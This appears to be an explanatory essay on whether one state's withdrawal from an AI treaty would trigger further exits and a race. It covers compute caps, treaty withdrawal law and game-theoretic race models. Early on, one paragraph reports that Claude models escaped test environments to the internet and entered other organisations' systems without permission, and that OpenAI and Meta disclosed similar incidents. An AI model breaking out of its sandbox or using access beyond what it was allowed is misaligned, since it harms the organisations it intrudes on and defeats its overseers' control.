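# Whether one state's exit from an AI treaty would set off other exits and a wider race

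## What an AI treaty would limit and what leaving it means

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. No state has yet signed one. Researchers and campaigners have written drafts, and one worry about all of them is that a party could leave. If a major power gave notice and began building as fast as it could, the other states able to build frontier AI might stay in, leave without racing, or leave and race. Their choice would depend partly on what the treaty had limited and on how the law lets a state leave.

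### What the parties would limit, and why

Most draft treaties would restrict AI by controlling compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, which developers measure in arithmetic operations. Compute comes from specialised chips that few companies can make, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can find these buildings and count the chips inside, which is much easier than finding ideas or software.

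A compute cap would forbid any training run above a set number of operations. Suppose the parties chose 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 a second and cross that cap in about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. In 100 days it would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations, some 35 times the cap. A cap means little unless the parties know where the chips are and what they are doing, so drafts pair it with chip monitoring through registers of chips, declared data centres, inspections and, in some versions, hardware that reports its own location or use. A party that had kept its chips could pass the cap within days of becoming free to do so, and could have a far larger model within months. Other states would have to get most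 of their warning from the law or from rules about the hardware, because the departing state would have little to build first.

Some drafts also restrict research. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed cap on operations allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If efficiency doubled every year, a run of 10^25 operations would after three years achieve what took 8 × 10^25 at the start. Limits on research would slow this, but governments would then have to police what scientists study and publish, which is harder to verify than the number of chips.

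States might accept all this because some of the dangers fall on everyone. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described out-of-control AI as, in theory, a threat to both China and the United States, though they disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. Smaller failures have already happened. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

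However, both governments value AI for global competition, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that this "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody wants to slow down alone. A treaty is supposed to solve this by making each party's restraint conditional on the others'. An exit therefore endangers the treaty, because the remaining parties lose part of what they were getting in return for their own restraint.

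### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

No binding international limit on AI development is in force. There are talks between the United States and China, summit declarations, and pledges by companies.

The talks became formal during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, when the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Each published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. The White House described a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. It promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council gave the same purpose but said the next exchange would be "in November". According to ABC News, the White House also said that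 both sides had agreed to adopt Trump's term, yet the State Council kept to "AI", as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). These differences matter little in themselves, but a treaty needs one text that both sides accept, and these were separate announcements. The incident channel could be useful in an exit crisis because one government could ask the other what it was doing, but it obliges neither to stop.

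Xi said at the summit that the two countries should keep the development of AI "always under human control", ABC News reported. A developer could claim to share that aim while building as fast as it liked. Analysts thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon but saw room for modest steps that might lead to closer diplomacy later.

The document whose name sounds most like a treaty's is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on 29 September 2026. No state is party to it. The signatories are leaders of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the same document under its other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Its single page of commitments has four layers, which Mascellino set out:

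- Each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes what they turn up.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these and see that the company acts on them.

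The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers limits the size or capability of the models a company may train. Deutscher (2026) noted in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called its reference to possible later "laws or regulations" vague. Published accounts of the accord's terms mention no exit clause, and it hardly needs one, because a company has no legal duty to withdraw from and could stop complying without telling anybody.

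Washington's other measures do not set limits either. Under an executive order of June 2026, a group led by the National Security Agency was to draw up a scheme that would let officials examine a company's finished models up to thirty days before release, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The declaration from the international AI summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, whereas the first such summit, in Britain in 2023, had put more weight on safety. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September that his administration would oppose global efforts to control AI, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, defended the accord as better than an international agreement that he does not expect to materialise, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers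 should too* (2026). There is some pressure for limits, however. Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026) reported the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

Any AI treaty may begin from unequal positions. Mahmood wrote that US policymakers want to extend the American lead to as much as two years before negotiating, hoping that China would settle early rather than face worse terms later. He doubted that this would work, arguing that past arms control succeeded between equals. But he also allowed for bilateral agreements in which one side accepted a disadvantage because it could not win the competition, which is the outcome the American strategy aims for. If the leader later left such a treaty, the party that had signed because it could not win might see little point in racing, or it might be frightened enough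 to try anyway.

### How a state leaves a treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. A state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give twelve months' notice.

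Arms control treaties usually have a withdrawal clause, and its wording has changed little since the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. A party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events", related to the treaty's subject, "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". After announcing its exit, it remains bound by the treaty's limits for a notice period. The test ban treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set this period at three months, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set it at six.

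Under the clause, the leaving state itself "decides" whether the events are extraordinary. Other states may call its reasons a pretext, but the clause gives no court the power to overrule it. If an AI treaty had the same clause, one party's departure to build frontier AI would plainly be an event related to the treaty's subject. Any other party could then use that departure as a legal ground for its own exit by saying that it endangered its supreme interests.

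The notice period partly offsets this. If both states must give six months' notice and the second gives it a week after the first, the second is bound by the treaty for only a week longer. It may still be at a disadvantage, because the first state chose the date and may have spent the previous year preparing. Some draft AI agreements change the standard terms to make leaving slower or less rewarding.

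Exit here means open, announced withdrawal. Limits can also lapse through suspension, expiry or secret violation. A state that suspends its duties stops performing some or all of them but remains a party, as Russia did in 2023 with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Suspension is easier to reverse than exit. Expiry frees all parties on a date they have known for years, so no state moves first. New START expired in February 2026. In a secret violation, a state claims to comply while breaking the rules, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a large biological weapons programme after joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. The other parties may learn of a violation late or argue for years about whether it happened, whereas they all learn of an open exit on the same day and can begin to respond at once.

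The effect of an exit also depends on how many parties the treaty has. When one side leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends for both. After the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia had no treaty left to leave, so the only question was whether it would build what the treaty had forbidden. A treaty with many members normally stays in force among the rest when one leaves. A lawful exit is not a breach, so it does not by itself release the remaining members, and each government has to decide whether to stay.

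An AI treaty could fall between these cases. It might have a hundred members, of which only two or three are capable parties, meaning members with enough chips, researchers and electricity to develop frontier AI soon after leaving. If there were two capable parties and one left, the treaty would remain legally in force for the other ninety-nine members, but only one of them would be a capable party. The number of remaining members would then be a misleading measure of how much the exit had weakened the treaty.

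### Cascades, sprints and leads

An exit cascade is a run of exits in which each departure helps cause the next. In 2020 the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights over its members' territory, and Russia left the next year, citing the American exit. In common-cause exits, states leave around the same time in response to the same outside event or threat, not to one another. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved in 2025 to leave the convention that bans anti-personnel mines, all citing the threat from Russia. The distinction depends on whether the later states would have left if the first had stayed, which is often hard to know because governments facing the same threat also consult each other. If a technical breakthrough made an AI treaty's compute cap useless, several states could leave in one month without any of them setting off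 the others.

Leaving the treaty is a legal act, separate from building more capable AI. A sprint is a state's effort to build more capable AI as fast as it can, and a counter-sprint is another state's sprint in response. The first mover is the first state to leave, whether or not it was ahead in AI technology.

The lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. A simple case shows how it behaves. Let two states start level. The first mover gains capability at a steady rate R, and the follower starts d months later and gains at rate r. After t months (once the follower has started) the first mover has gained Rt and the follower r(t − d). Dividing the gap by the follower's speed gives

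lead = [Rt − r(t − d)] / r = d + t(R/r − 1).

If both are equally fast, the second term is zero and the lead stays at d, so a follower that starts three months late remains three months behind. If the first mover is 50% faster, the lead after a year is nine months. The follower closes the gap only if it is faster, and one that is 25% faster needs fifteen months. Real programmes do not advance at steady rates, and followers can copy, but the example shows that answering a sprint does not by itself remove a head start.

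A counter-sprint may still make the race more dangerous. A developer's safety margin is the time it has for testing and caution before a rival overtakes it. A developer that is eight months ahead can use nearly eight months for extra tests and still be first. If a rival's counter-sprint cuts that lead to three months, the developer is still ahead but has lost five months it could have used to be careful. Its beliefs about its rival matter as much as the truth, because a developer that wrongly thinks a competitor is close will also hurry.

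Whether the other states would leave is a separate question from what they would achieve by leaving. A government might leave to keep its options open, or in protest, and build nothing. It might stay in the treaty and race anyway, by suspending its obligations or by cheating. Or it might leave at once, spend everything it could on trying to catch up, and still end up as many months behind as when it started.

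## Game theory: when the remaining states would follow

When one capable state announces its exit, each of the others can accept it, bargain, punish the leaver or leave too. Accepting means staying in the treaty and tolerating whatever the leaver builds. Most members have little choice but to accept, because they could not build frontier AI themselves. Great powers find acceptance harder, though the United States did not attack the Soviet Union after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949.

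The remaining states can bargain by offering the leaver new terms before the notice period ends, such as a higher compute cap, safety tests that both sides witness, or limits on what a powerful system may do. The leaver would have to persuade them that it will keep a second promise just after withdrawing from the first. Allowing inspectors into its data centres would help, but inspections may be the reason it is leaving.

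The remaining states could punish the one that left with financial sanctions or by cutting off its access to chips and cloud computing, then escalate to sabotage or the threat of military strikes. The Stuxnet worm, an earlier case of sabotage, wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010 and set back the country's nuclear programme without ending it. A state rich enough to race ahead in AI could probably withstand sanctions for years, and sabotage against a nuclear power could start a war.

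Matching means leaving the treaty too and racing to develop AI in response. A government can combine it with the other responses, for example by developing AI quickly to gain leverage in talks. Most formal work on AI races is about the choice between matching and holding back.

### What matching is worth

Put numbers on three outcomes. Winning the race is worth 1, losing it safely is worth b, and a disaster that ruins everyone is worth 0. If the remaining state holds back, the first mover wins for certain and disaster strikes with probability h₁. If the remaining state matches, it wins with probability q, and the probability of disaster is h₂. It gains by matching when

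(q + (1 − q)b)(1 − h₂) > b(1 − h₁).

The left side is the average value of racing multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. The right side is the value of losing multiplied by the chance that the other state's sprint ends without disaster.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let b = 0.5, q = 0.4 and h₁ = 0.1. Holding back is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If a second sprint raises the risk of disaster to 0.3, matching is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the state matches. At a risk of 0.4, matching is worth only 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the state holds back. The break-even risk is about 0.36, more than three times the risk if the state holds back.

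The answer depends heavily on how bad it is to lose. If losing were worth 0.8, the break-even risk would fall to 0.18. Cutting the state's chance of winning to 0.1 would have the same effect. If losing is worth nothing, the right side is zero and the state matches at any risk short of certain disaster. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar argument, in which Washington and Beijing race at high risk because each thinks "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty" worse than a probable catastrophe. That puts b at or below zero, which is a strong assumption about what the winner would do to the loser.

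### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

The inequality describes a state whose rival has already left. Whether anyone would leave in the first place also depends on the value of mutual restraint, set here at 0.7. A state that leaves alone wins for certain, so leaving alone is worth 1 − h₁. Keeping b at 0.5 and q at 0.4, different risks produce different games:

| Game | h₁ | h₂ | Both stay | Leave alone | Match a leaver | Hold back |
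|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Stag hunt | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.385 | 0.325 |
| Chicken | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, or assurance game, a state does better by racing only if it expects the other to race, so each would rather stay in the treaty if it trusts the other to stay. In chicken, each state would like to be the only one racing, but if the other is already racing, joining in is so dangerous that it does better to hold back.

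Much of the argument about AI treaties has been over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, worked out where one turns into the other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The winner receives A and the loser B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

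(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a stag hunt when c is the larger. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.25, for example, the left side is 1.5, so a shared cost above 1.5 makes joint restraint stable.

According to the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss in a disaster. The essay assumes that the outcome where nobody builds is worth zero and that losing is as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) likewise calls the race a trust dilemma. It argues that the assumptions used to justify racing, such as a decisive military advantage for the winner, also make the race extremely dangerous.

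The opposing argument is that a state that breaks out could quickly gain a permanent lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, wrote in 2024 that any arms control arrangement for superintelligence looked "extremely unstable", because a state could break out easily and a rival a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, the commentator whom the essay mainly answers, added that a state can retaliate after a nuclear strike but not once its rival has a working superintelligence.

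If the stag hunt view is right, a treaty is easier to keep than its critics think, because no party that trusts the others wants to leave. But once one state has left and is openly racing, the others know what to expect from it, and the best reply in a stag hunt is to race too. Abraham and colleagues found this in every version of their model. In the model, the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so once one has accelerated, the other adds no danger by joining in. The remaining state would therefore follow in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

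This assumes that a second sprint adds no risk. Abraham and colleagues noted that strategies would change if the risk were higher with two countries accelerating than with one. The essay's author conceded to a reader that if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, restraint could be the best choice whatever the other side did, at least when the risk is high.

### When the disaster cancels out

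The most pessimistic result on matching comes from a model that makes the same assumption about risk. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considered two states close to deploying AGI. The system is worth V if it is safe, which has probability π. The state that deploys first pays a cost I, and its rival receives a share S of the value. A disaster costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

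first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. But deploying is worth more than nothing only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Between these two values lies what Tan called the suicide region, where a state deploys although it expects to lose by it. If the winner takes everything (S = 0), π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 20, the region runs from V = 1.25 to V = 6.25. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 11.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster does not slow the race but widens the range in which states race at an expected loss.

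Tan contrasted this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that waits keeps the peace, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI case, the incentive to deploy first is even stronger if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. With the same numbers, a state that rates its own chance of safe deployment at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 would deploy first however small the prize. Tan inferred that a limited disaster would probably not stop such a race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. One way to change them is to share the benefits, because equal shares remove the gain from going first.

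The same cancellation occurs in the matching inequality. If h₁ and h₂ are equal, the survival terms drop out, and matching is the better choice whenever the state has any chance of winning and would rather win than lose. But Tan's account of safety suggests that they are unequal. In the model, π grows with the time τ spent on safety research, as 1 − e^(−λτ). If the learning rate λ were 0.1 a month, twelve months of research would give a 70% chance of safety and six months only 45%. A counter-sprint that frightened the first mover into deploying after six months instead of twelve would therefore raise the risk of disaster from 30% to 55%. With b = 0.5 and q = 0.4 as before, matching would be worth about 0.32 and holding back 0.35, so the remaining state should stay out. The size of the disaster matters again, because the worse it is, the closer a safe defeat comes in value to a win.

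Tan's model leaves this out because it compares payoffs at the moment of deployment, when the race is already under way. It also assumes that the two states are identical and that the loser gets almost nothing. A state that receives notice of an exit has not yet begun to race, and its decision could still change how much time the first mover thinks it has.

In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), holding back reduces the danger. A state that races to superintelligence and wins causes a disaster 15% of the time, while one that pauses and still wins never does. The paper derives how harmful a disaster must be for a state to pause if its rival pauses, and the higher level of harm at which it would pause even if its rival races. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the formulas put these thresholds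 at about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of winning. Between them, the treaty is stable while both states trust it, but if one leaves, the other races too. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, so the width of this dangerous range depends heavily on a parameter that nobody can measure.

The effect of an exit also depends on which state leaves. Suppose two states are so unequal that the stronger would win 88% of races on equal terms. By the same formulas, if the weaker state raced, the stronger would hold back once a disaster was about 1.4 times as bad as winning was good. If the stronger state raced, the weaker would hold back only once a disaster was more than 16 times as bad. The weaker state's restraint adds little safety because that state would probably have lost anyway. In this model, an exit by the stronger state is therefore more likely to lead the other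 to race.

This carries over only partly, because the model assumes that a pausing state can still win. That assumption fits a slow, careful programme better than a treaty party that has stopped at a compute cap. If the party that stayed in could not win at all, the danger would depend only on the racer, and the disaster would cancel out of the comparison, as it does for Tan. The case for holding back after an exit therefore depends mainly on whether a second sprint makes the first more dangerous.

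### Threats to follow

A state can also announce in advance how it will respond to an exit. A trigger strategy is a rule such as "we will stay in as long as you do, and race if you leave". Under the harshest version, the grim trigger, the state keeps racing forever once another state has left.

The prisoner's dilemma in the table shows how the threat of matching can deter a state from leaving. A first mover that expected to race alone would get 0.90 by leaving, compared with 0.70 by staying. If the other state matches, the first mover wins with probability 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 0.3, so leaving is worth only 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, less than staying. The threat is believable because the other state would prefer matching (0.49) to holding back (0.45).

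In the game of chicken, following another state out of the treaty is worth less than holding back, so a threat to follow looks like a bluff and the first mover can hope for its payoff of 0.90. A state that is too prudent to follow therefore makes the first exit more attractive. It could avoid this by committing in advance, for instance with a law that automatically ends its treaty limits when another capable party leaves. The first mover would then expect 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and should stay in the treaty.

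But if the first mover leaves anyway, because it misread the threat or a new government did not care, the same law starts a race that the responding state would rather have avoided. Each state gets less than it had under the treaty, and the risk of disaster is 40% when it could have been 10%. Anything that makes a threat to follow more certain also makes a race more certain if the threat fails. A milder trigger, such as a limited counter-sprint with a standing offer to return to the treaty, makes it easier to restore the treaty but deters a determined first mover less.

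A head start weakens these threats. Suppose the first mover's secret preparation cut the other state's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Matching would then be worth 0.385 to the other state and holding back would be worth 0.45, so the first mover could expect to race alone.

Threats may also lose force as AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to many rounds, with a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Until it does, countries collect ordinary returns from their AI programmes. If the chance of arrival is 5% a round, AGI's benefits and dangers carry about one-twentieth of the weight of those returns in the decision whether to accelerate. At 50%, they carry equal weight. A country that values the first-mover advantage above the added risk may therefore keep to a treaty while AGI looks distant and leave when it looks close. However, *Equilibrium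 Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extended a series of games to include risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and concluded that these could create conditions for cooperation.

### Racing and pacing

In the models so far, a state mostly picks one course and keeps to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two competing firms can change speed at any moment, choosing any value between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (a full race). Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety line, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the line. When it is above the line, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk does not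 fall as that firm gets further above the line. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

The economists then compared two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other and with the safety line advance along it together. If one is ahead, the laggard races to catch up while the leader decides when to wait. Each pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

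Which patterns are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, a single number that sums up how dangerous it is to race from the safety line:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and firms cannot keep up permanent joint pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one example, Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at 0.9, where both patterns are possible and both firms prefer pacing. They then considered whether a firm with a small lead should slow down if its rival never will. Slowing until the rival caught up was worth 0.3396 for each unit of initial profit, while racing at once was worth 0.3448, only about 1.5% more. A remaining state in this position would follow a committed racer, but a fairly small change in the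 danger or the payoffs could reverse that choice.

The pacing pattern also suggests a more hopeful reading of a counter-sprint, in which the laggard races only until it reaches the leader's level, helping to restore joint restraint. This requires the leader to be willing to wait, which it won't be if the safety line is too far behind.

Fudenberg and Koh also examined the grim trigger, in which firms respond to any defection by racing forever. If that threat is credible, firms that start level on the safety line can sustain permanent pacing exactly when they prefer it to permanent racing. The threat therefore cannot preserve a treaty whose parties would rather race.

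Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose a rival can see a firm's internal models only when the firm deploys them, after a lag. A firm that secretly goes to full speed then gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond. With g at one half and a lag of six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. Firms can sustain pacing at any lag when the hazard is high and at no lag when it is low. In between, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on a developer's internal models would shorten the lag. A state's open exit from a treaty is visible at once, but its preparations may not be. A treaty that lets inspectors see training runs as well as finished products would reduce what the first state to leave could gain from preparing in secret.

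*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop racing but never restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If each finds out slowly enough, both may race until disaster. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that the other is rational and not a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster detection does not always help, because at middling levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. A state that left an AI treaty could do damage both by sending inspectors home, which would slow detection, and by convincing the remaining states that it will never stop, which would lower trust.

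Both models describe two identical firms that maximise profit, and the economists only suggested that their results might carry over to the United States and China. Governments care about citizens' lives as well as revenue, while the firms in these models count only their own lost profits, so pacing should be easier for governments. But neither model includes a military threat, and the players in both know exactly how dangerous the technology is. Two governments that disagreed about the danger might also disagree about which game they were playing.

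### Chains of exits

An exit cascade follows a pattern that the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, using riots as his main example. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. In a treaty, a state with threshold 0 leaves even if no other state has left, and a state with threshold 2 leaves once two others have.

Suppose a state's threshold is the number of other states that must leave before it will. If five states have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first leaves on its own, its exit prompts the second to leave, those two exits prompt the third, and so on until all five have left. If the second state's threshold is 2 instead of 1, only the first state leaves, because no other state will leave after a single exit. Raising one state's threshold by one therefore cuts the number of exits from five to one. Someone who knew only the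 states' average willingness to leave could not have predicted either outcome.

The matching inequality shows where such thresholds might come from. Suppose that one sprint carries a 10% risk of disaster, two carry 30% and three carry 35%. After the first exit, a state with a 20% chance of winning stays in the treaty, because matching is worth 0.42 to it and holding back is worth 0.45. If a second state leaves, joining the race adds only 5 percentage points of risk, compared with 20 before. Even if the state's chance of winning drops to 15%, matching is worth about 0.37 and holding back 0.35, so it leaves. Its threshold is therefore two exits by other states. The result depends on how the danger grows with the number of racers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found a critical number of firms above which firms race even though they expect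 achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

Long chains of exits matter less if only two states are able to race. Whether they do then depends on whether the second has a threshold of 1, meaning that it would leave after a single exit. Granovetter's model also counts every exit equally, but a capable state may ignore the departure of a dozen small states and react at once to its main rival's. Some members without frontier programmes would still matter. If a state that makes chips or chipmaking machines left the treaty, it could sell them to a first mover that the remaining members were trying to cut off.

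## Race models: what several simultaneous sprints do to safety

If the other capable parties do leave the treaty and sprint, many writers expect safety to suffer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warned that striving to reach AGI first could set off a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. Most mathematical models of such races also predict that safety will suffer, but a few do not. The models differ mainly in where the danger lies and how much a small lead is worth.

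People use the phrase "multipolar race" for three different changes: more states may be racing, a follower may have narrowed the gap, or the racers may be putting in more total effort, in chips, money and researchers. A counter-sprint always adds a racer and usually adds effort. It also keeps the gap smaller than if the follower had stood still, but the follower catches up only if it is faster than the leader.

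### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a short model that many later papers extend. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level, with success having probability s and disaster 1 − s.

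The number µ sets how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution. If µ is 10, most gaps in ability between two teams are larger than that. If µ is 0.1, a reckless team will beat a careful team with much more ability.

A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. (The value of losing safely, b in the matching inequality, is 1 − e.)

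Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − ∆. Winning that way is worth about s − ∆ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

s − ∆ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ ∆/e.

The leader takes as much care as it can without letting the follower overtake, so it chooses a safety level of s = ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead, or complete safety if ∆ is larger than e. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. With a lead of 0.5, the chance is zero. A smaller lead leaves less room for precautions, and at 0.1 the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

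If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the team gains εes/µ. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). Doubling the number of teams therefore halves the safety level, because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own safety cuts.

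In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. It then chooses a safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and the weakest teams take the most risk.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. With µ = 2, the formulas give these results:

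| Enmity | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used this result to study a pledge by firms to give part of their profits to good causes if they win. If the firms consider such donations only 20% as bad as a disaster, a pledge of half the profits multiplies the effective enmity by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. A leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) would then raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.54. Bova and colleagues also found that firms rarely want to withdraw from the pledge once they learn where they stand in the race, but acknowledged that a firm that had already won might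 be powerful enough to break its promise.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when teams know no one's capability, including their own, or when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others. If the teams could see each other's capabilities, the same change would raise the chance from 10% to 22%.

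In this model, the race is always at least as safe when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, as when they know something. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on µ and e. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk of disaster is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. At µ = 2, the risks are 19% and 23%, so knowing both is more dangerous. Teams that know each other's capabilities cut corners when the race is close but take fewer risks when one team is far ahead.

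Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so the state with the higher score does not always win. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chances by more. In their main example, letting states see each other's capabilities increased the danger only when decisiveness was above about 6, the level at which a state ahead by 0.1 points wins about 65% of the time. Below that level, it made states safer.

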